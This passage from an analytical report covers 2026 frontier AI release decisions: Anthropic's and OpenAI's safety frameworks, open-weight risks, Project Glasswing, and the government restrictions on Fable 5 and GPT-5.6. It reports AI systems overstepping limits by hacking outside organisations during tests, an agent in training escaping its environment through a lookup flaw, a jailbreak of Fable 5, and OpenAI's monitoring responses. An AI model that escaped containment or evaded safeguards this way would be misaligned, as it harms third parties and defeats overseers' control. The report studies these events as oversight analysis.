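The comparison with Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 near the border of CB-2, so a series of models could cross it even if each differed only modestly from the last. The list of weaknesses is more useful because Anthropic can check every new model against the same list. It also makes the company's reasoning easier to test, because the main argument Anthropic used for Mythos 5 will no longer hold once a model reliably produces new ideas and stops following flawed plans. Anthropic says Opus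 5.5 failed to improve on "several" of the weaknesses, which leaves open whether it improved on the others.

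## From classification to release: the argument and its objections

A company can conclude that a model has a dangerous capability and release it anyway. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, then put it on general release with extra safeguards. OpenAI sells access to models that meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Getting from "this model is dangerous" to "do not release it" takes a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

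- The model has a dangerous capability, or there is a serious chance that it does.
- The planned release would give that capability to people who cannot get it now.
- The developer has not shown that its safeguards are sufficient for that form of release.
- The expected harm from releasing the model in that form now is greater than the benefit.

Therefore the developer should not release the model in that form now.

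Strictly speaking, the claim about harm and benefit would be enough by itself. But nobody can measure the expected harm of a release directly, so people have to support the claim with the capability, the wider access and the unproven safeguards. The case is much weaker if any one of these is missing.

The conclusion that a model is too dangerous to release also applies only to a particular form of release at a particular time. An argument against publishing a model's weights may not count against offering the same model as a hosted service. If the argument rests on the model's ability to find software flaws, it may no longer hold months later, once companies have fixed those flaws.

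### What OpenAI has to show before a release

OpenAI's 2025 framework puts the burden of proof on the company. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI cannot release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A release can therefore fail this requirement just because nobody has tested the safeguards properly.

The evidence goes into a Safeguards Report. Staff first identify the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm in the planned release. For each one, they choose safeguards, decide how to measure their effectiveness, and set the level of effectiveness required. The report contains the results, an assessment of the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the evidence.

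OpenAI considers malicious users and misaligned models separately. For malicious users, it might argue that the model will refuse to help however they ask, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model cannot carry out a harmful plan alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that people and other AI systems will notice and stop it. The form of release determines which of these arguments matter most. A release to fifty vetted security firms depends heavily on trust, while a release to the public must rely on refusals and monitoring.

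The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the report. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different form of release. As with capability findings, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), that committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release, and directors making safety decisions must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That power would be a strong check if the committee were willing to use it against the company's executives.

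Under the framework, the advisory group weighs four things: the model's capability, the harm it could lead to, the safeguards, and the risk that already exists because of other companies' models. It does not list the benefits of release. Read literally, the framework is therefore stricter than the argument above, because a model with inadequate safeguards should stay unreleased however useful it would be. In practice, people who think a model is very valuable can probably interpret the word "sufficiently" in a way that takes its benefits into account.

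One objection to requiring proof in advance is that some of the best evidence about safeguards comes from letting people try to get around them. This objection is fair for a hosted model, which a company can offer to a few thousand users and withdraw if the safeguards fail, but it is much weaker when the company cannot undo the release.

### Rivals and open models catch up within months

One objection to withholding a model is that doing so seems pointless if criminals can download an equally capable open-weight model within months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months.

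Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave more recent figures on 30 November 2026. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he wrote that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice, so he had some reason to make rivals sound close. All of these figures also describe general ability, and a model can match another's average score while remaining much worse at breaking into hardened networks.

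The usual reply is that a few months are valuable if defenders use them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It recommends that defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available.

The value of such a window depends on how fast people make repairs. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use. The table shows the share of those flaws still unrepaired when attackers get a comparable model, for two invented rates of repair.

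| Share of remaining flaws that defenders fix each month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61% still open | 38% | 14% |
| 3% | 91% still open | 83% | 69% |

At the faster rate, a six-month delay removes most of the danger, and a three-month delay removes more than a third. At the slower rate, a delay achieves little. Large technology companies may be close to the faster rate, but a hospital whose scanner runs on unmaintained software is probably slower still. Finding a flaw isn't enough, because a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers.

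A delay is harder to justify on these grounds in biology, because no company can distribute a patch for the human immune system in a few months. Vaccines, better ventilation and the screening of DNA orders all help, but governments have been slow to adopt them, as the overdue American update on screening shows. A six-month delay would still keep the model from attackers for six months, which has some value, but the gain is one-off and legitimate users lose the same six months.

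The size of the gap also depends partly on what leading companies release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigates users for distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs to copy its abilities. If distillation works well, rivals can catch up more easily after a wide release than after a restricted one. Anyone who objects that others will soon have the same ability therefore can't treat the timing as fixed.

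None of this justifies a restriction that a company imposes and then forgets. If nobody has fixed anything by the time a comparable open model appears, the delay will have deprived defenders of a useful tool without leaving them any better prepared.

### What restriction costs defenders and researchers

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview uncovered serious flaws by the thousand, and that no major browser or operating system was free of them. Defenders who find such flaws first can fix them before attackers use them, so withholding the model from everyone would leave many flaws in place.

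Developers would like to avoid this problem by blocking only the harmful uses. thezvi, in *AI #173*, doubts that they can distinguish offensive from defensive ability finely enough. If a safeguard blocks requests to attack software but allows very similar programming requests, users can get around it by rephrasing. To prevent this, a company would have to remove much of the model's ability to write code, which is what most customers are paying for. The problem is probably less severe in biology, where a company can block whole subjects such as virology without affecting most users, although virologists would lose much of the model's usefulness.

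Vetted access is the most promising compromise. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for cyber defenders and offers a life-sciences model called Rosalind to approved researchers. Vetting changes who gains the capability and adds a safeguard, so an objection to general release may not apply to vetted access.

But vetting favours people who are easy to vet. A large bank has a security department, lawyers and a record that OpenAI can check. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used by thousands of companies, or a biologist at a university unknown to OpenAI's staff, may have none of these. Attackers also have an incentive to pose as defenders or steal their accounts. Stricter vetting keeps out more attackers but also excludes more of the people who most need the help, and there is no obvious level of strictness that avoids both errors.

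### A private company decides who gets access

Restricting a model gives its developer unusual power to decide which banks, governments and laboratories get the best tool for finding flaws and which have to wait. The developer could favour large customers or refuse competitors, and outsiders would struggle to tell those choices from safety decisions.

This is a serious objection to letting a company decide alone, but not to restriction itself. A company that releases a dangerous model to everyone also decides for the rest of society, and people who never use the model may bear the consequences. The objection supports public rules for both releasing and restricting models.

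Anthropic argues for such rules. It wants the government to have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses catastrophic risks, with penalties that are based on the developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic would benefit if rules also bound its competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. OpenAI complained in an essay of 30 November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Shared standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

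Governments can already intervene to some extent. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the companies that build the models still do much of the testing themselves, so a government that wants to intervene has to rely largely on what they find and report.

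Tying release to a company's own findings also gives the people who make them a reason to avoid any finding that would automatically lead to a very expensive halt. In February 2026 Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, said that its earlier commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, for little safety benefit. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports this as part of his case for dropping the promise to pause.

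Karnofsky's point is a good one, but a company could respond to it without dropping the consequence. It could have outsiders make the finding, or it could make the first consequence fairly mild, such as better monitoring, and halt only if the safeguards don't work. Without any consequence, staff would have less reason to distort the result, but there would also be less point in asking for it.

### Open weights are the hardest case

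Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most safeguards stop working. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five practices developers use against extreme misuse. The table compares how well they work in a hosted service and in an open-weight release.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | The model lacks some knowledge | The same, but users can train the knowledge back in or let the model search for it |
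| Training the model to refuse | Users have to trick the model | Users can train the refusals away |
| Monitoring | The developer can see suspicious requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Access control | The developer can vet or ban users | Anyone with a copy can use the model |
| Evaluation before release | The developer can correct a mistake later | The mistake is permanent |

Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights can make earlier reports on its capabilities and safeguards inapplicable. A new Safeguards Report for a model at the High level would be very hard to write, because OpenAI could not claim that the model would refuse harmful requests, that monitoring would catch attackers or that only trustworthy people had access. OpenAI would therefore have great difficulty publishing the weights of such a model under its own rules, unless it relied on the clause that lets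 it adjust its safeguards when a rival has been less careful.

So for open weights, the release decision depends almost entirely on the capability test. OpenAI faced this in August 2025, when it prepared to publish gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The ordinary versions scored below its thresholds, but an attacker could fine-tune them. OpenAI therefore tried to make the model dangerous before anyone else could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company, described this method that month and called it malicious fine-tuning.

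The researchers trained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they had it work as a programming agent on hacking exercises. They then compared its performance with that of OpenAI's hosted models and other companies' open-weight models.

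Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over them. OpenAI's advisory group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company published the weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses, because it measures the capabilities of the model an attacker could have. OpenAI also probably had more computing power and expertise than most people who would try this. But the result is a lower bound, because it describes what one team could do in the summer of 2025. Someone may later find a better way to train the model or connect it to better tools, and copies of gpt-oss will still be available then.

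The comparison with other open-weight models is a marginal-risk argument, but the problem of the rising baseline mattered less here because OpenAI also found that the model itself was below High. If the model had been above High and OpenAI had released it because rivals' models were nearly as dangerous, the decision would have depended entirely on the comparison.

Precaution is also harder to apply to open-weight models. A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI dealt with its uncertainty about ChatGPT agent by adding safeguards. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, because users could have removed the safeguards. A developer that is unsure about an open-weight model has to either publish it or withhold it.

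A company can at least choose when to publish a model's weights. It could offer the model as a hosted service for a year, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights once defences had improved. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. A year with little misuse would be only modest evidence of safety, though, because people who gave up when the hosted model refused might have gone further with a copy that didn't. The delay also hurts researchers who need the weights to study how models work, and users who can't send private data to another company's servers.

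### A withheld model is still in use

The argument for restriction is only that a developer should not release a model in a certain form. The model still exists, and the developer's staff will usually keep testing it and using it for their own work.

Several companies learned in 2026 that this can be dangerous. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists some incidents besides the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a cybersecurity test after a set-up mistake gave it internet access. Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, in one case by guessing passwords. None of these incidents involved a customer misusing a product, so restricting who may use it would not have prevented them.

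Ordinary internal work can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions rather than one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. But a replay tests the monitor on failures its designers already know about, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would handle new ones.

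The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the same point about timing more generally. It warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

### OpenAI's reviews before internal and external use

OpenAI requires safety reviews of both the model and its safeguards before internal use and again before external release. According to an account OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, the safeguards change at each stage because the model's environment changes.

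| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no internet connection | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff's real work, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External release | Products for individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

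Research relies most on containment because, in OpenAI's view, nobody can yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 lists three reasons OpenAI gives for strict controls at this stage. First, the models have not finished the safety training and reviews that come before a release. Second, researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Third, a model in training takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

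OpenAI calls the move to internal use a major change in risk, because the model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before that move, staff test whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and they replay records of real programming work to see how it tends to behave. They also test how easy the model is to monitor. Monitoring is easier, for instance, when a model writes out its intention to cheat before it does so. OpenAI then monitors all internal use of its frontier models, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

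An incident on 20 September shows both the value and the limits of this approach. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in how its environment looked up internet addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now has a 35-second cut-off for research models, but it helps only once someone decides to use it. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

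OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues for moving some checks even earlier. It proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts and scores. OpenAI describes a full safety case, like those in aviation, as an aspiration.

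Outsiders have few ways to check any of this, because an internal model has no public users who might notice a problem. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Their first assessments focus on training and internal use. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

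ITPro also reports that California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations yet. But if even a fraction of the 80 incidents happened as alleged, outside assessors have plenty to examine that a review just before public release would have missed.

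### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced measures that go beyond restricting a single model. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up with development, according to Scripps News. It has also delayed early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will use the time to move staff to safety projects and better protect its model weights. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* also reports that the company postponed full internal deployment of one frontier model.

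Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wants to slow down enough to make development safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe this was impossible.

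Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to develop later models, because a pause on general release alone would have left it free to use its best models to build better ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure.

A 14-day wait matters little while a new generation of models takes many months. If a generation took six months, the wait would lengthen it by at most about 8%. But if AI research sped up until a generation took four weeks, the case OpenAI's framework describes, the same wait could make each generation take 50% longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could make it take three to four times as long. The rule would therefore slow development most when development was fastest, which is when people would most need the time. The slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest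 if older models could do much of the work during the wait.

The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it. Scripps News reports that the pause has led to "costly delays". The company went public on 19 November and now has investors who would like new products. Amodei has asked for laws that would apply to every developer. As Mathur describes his proposal, companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release.

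## Three restricted releases of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, the US government and OpenAI each restricted access to a leading model because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, although its own policy had no threshold for cyber abilities. In June the government issued an export-control order on Anthropic's next models and then asked OpenAI to stagger a release. In August and September OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to GPT-6 Astra.

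### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

When Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not put Mythos Preview on general release, it had much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of roughly one paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then read each report and discarded the trivial ones.

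The oldest flaw they found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value far enough out of range to overflow the arithmetic, which made OpenBSD treat the same number as both below one limit and above another. OpenBSD then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to it, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

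A flaw is much more dangerous once someone has written an exploit, a program that uses it to break in. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a remote machine overnight and had a complete working exploit the next morning. This is the most worrying result for the threat model, because writing exploits used to take skills that few people have. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill at writing exploits one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

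These researchers all work for Anthropic. In April they could describe fewer than 1% of the flaws because nobody had fixed the rest. For some of the others, they published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that readers can later use to check that Anthropic had the findings when it said it did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute provided an outside check. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

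Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since 3 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The test was also easier than a real attack. The model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

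In May, Cheng and colleagues published stronger evidence on exploits, using a new academic benchmark, ExploitBench. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its choice in V8, while no other model tested in the same way did so with any of them. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but the academics who built the benchmark checked the transcripts.

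### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were the Linux Foundation and ten large American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

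Its stated reason was that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed to act first. It hoped to release models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

Anthropic made the decision and chose the partners itself, so Glasswing is a clear case of a private company deciding who gets a powerful tool. The company partly conceded the problem by suggesting that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work. It later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

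### Did later events justify restricting Mythos Preview?

Anthropic was right that rivals would soon catch up. In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 and became the first model to complete the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said in late June that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By that measure, Anthropic's lead in writing exploits lasted less than three months. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at this level to become widely available in six to 12 months.

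A delay this short helps only if defenders use it well, and some partners did. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a few weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The figures below combine Anthropic's count of findings in May, the Cloud Security Alliance's count of reports and fixes on the same date, and a later tally of Anthropic's public ledger in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

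| | 22 May | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 |

Most of the findings had not reached the people who could fix them. Outside firms or Anthropic's staff checked most of the serious findings before Anthropic reported them, which was slow. Anthropic skipped this step when maintainers asked it to, and by 22 May it had sent 1,129 unchecked reports, 175 of them on flaws that the model rated high or critical. But some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the flaws reported and under 2% of those found.

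The flaws may also be less serious than Anthropic suggested. In April, its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and they confirmed that rating for only 62%. Among findings in the later ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers are probably the better judges, because they know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but he was checking Anthropic's own records.

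In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic could reply that it was mostly worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws, and it had already said that many public models could find large numbers of them. It is reasonable for Anthropic to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But the discrepancies Garrity found are in totals that Anthropic could correct without revealing anything dangerous.

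Restricting Mythos Preview still seems to have been the right decision. The ability was real, an outside body had confirmed much of it, and some of the most widely used software became safer. But the restriction ended before defenders had fixed most of the flaws. About nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. By then, maintainers had fixed very few of the flaws found in open-source software.

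The case for general release therefore depended on the new safeguards. On 22 May Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 within three weeks. Anthropic says that it, two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch, but the US government objected to the safeguards within days.

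### The export-control order of 12 June

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to separate its customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

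The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban* cites a Politico report that Amazon had found the bypass and that word of it reached the White House and the National Security Agency. Before the order, about half a dozen senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, took part in three calls with Dario Amodei, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Amodei argued that the bypass was much less dangerous than one that would remove all the model's safeguards.

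The technique was apparently to ask Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model identified a few minor, known flaws. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* quotes Anthropic as replying that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same and that defenders used this ability every day.

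Anthropic's reply is a marginal-risk argument, and a good one if the bypass gave people no more than other models already offered. However, a demonstration on minor flaws does not show that the same request would fail on serious ones. The request is also hard to block, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Without published details of the technique, outsiders could not tell whether the government had overreacted or Anthropic had underestimated the problem.

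The ban on foreigners did not fit the reported problem very well either. If Fable 5's safeguards were weak, an American criminal could get round them as easily as a foreign one. The ban makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign militaries and intelligence services, and The Indian Express reports concerns about misuse by those of China and Russia. But a foreign intelligence service could probably use an American's account, and the ban also cut off allied companies and Anthropic's foreign staff.

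Nearly 80 technical experts and chief executives asked the government in an open letter to revoke the order. In the last week of June, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days.

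According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick publicly explained that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. These commitments may well be useful, but other developers can't learn from them how resistant to jailbreaks their own models have to be. Anthropic has said that making any model completely resistant is probably impossible, so a government that requires safeguards has to decide how much failure it will accept.

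### Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6

Before the government lifted that order, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told his staff that officials would approve access one customer at a time. OpenAI accepted this but told the government it was "not our preferred long term model", according to thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.

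In late June, OpenAI previewed the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. After more testing and several meetings, the government approved a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July, about two weeks after the restricted preview began.

An unnamed source told Axios, as quoted by thezvi, that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that capable. "Mythos-like" names a model without describing what that model can do, so although the phrase sounds like a capability threshold, officials could have meant several things by it.

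| Possible meaning of "Mythos-like" | Models that would qualify |
|---|---|
| Finds many real flaws in software | Many public models, by Anthropic's account |
| Completes The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 attempts | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| Matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits on ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, by OpenAI's account |
| Shares Mythos's underlying model | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

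If the June order's standard was The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 had already met it in May, yet the order didn't cover that model. If the standard was ExploitBench, the government could have published a score and let companies test their own models. Mythos Preview also changed as a standard, since its newer version did better than the one Anthropic announced in April.

thezvi expected confusion between what Mythos alone could do and the much easier task of reproducing one of its findings. He guessed that GPT-5.6 would be good but not especially Mythos-like. He also worried that officials who misunderstood the difference would demand that companies "fix" jailbreaks in a way nobody can.

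His main objection was to the process, which he called opaque and ad hoc. The government had published no criteria for which models it would review, no deadline for its answer and no rule for choosing which customers could get access first. A company could not know in advance what it had to prove, and a rejected customer would not know why. Officials could also use approval as leverage over unrelated matters. That worry was plausible for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

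thezvi acknowledged that the treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against the suspicion that the June order was simply aimed at Anthropic. He also preferred some government involvement to the earlier policy of doing nothing. He thought a review of a few weeks would do little harm, because companies need some of that time before a release anyway. But he thought months of delay would start to erode the American lead over China, which he put at about nine months.

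Reviewing releases also does not restrict development. OpenAI could keep training its next model while it waited for permission to sell GPT-5.6. The writer Andrew Curran, whom thezvi quotes, therefore denied that the policy was a victory for safety and predicted a growing gap between what laboratories have and what the public can use. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began within two weeks of the GPT-5.6 preview, came from a model that a laboratory had but the public could not use.

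### The order on "covered frontier models"

By 8 July President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a more regular, voluntary process. Developers could give the government "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The time limit and defined class of models would address two of the complaints about GPT-5.6.

A month later the framework was still unclear. Officials briefed selected companies in early August, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that companies did not yet know how to approach the government, how long reviews would take or who would examine their models. The framework did not define a sufficient national risk or a state-of-the-art model, although it relied on both ideas.

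Participation is also less voluntary than it sounds, because a developer that declined would know that the government had forced a competitor's models offline in a single evening. That threat might make companies cooperate, but it works best when they can guess what officials want.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework did define the ability in question. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

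- It can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, which was still in development, met this threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice. Help Net Security pointed out that this was a preliminary finding, not yet a classification. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

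On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, where four months earlier the best model had gained full control with about half the flaws. But the flaws in ExploitBench are public, so Astra might have seen solutions in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

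Experts also directed Astra in attacking a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It put together one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

These results show that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. They are weaker evidence for the word "many", because the published examples involve only browsers and an operating system. OpenAI may have had other results. If the evidence did fall slightly short, classifying the model as Critical was the cautious choice. AISI's later finding that Astra could take over a defended test network makes the classification look right.

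### Did OpenAI follow its own halt rule?

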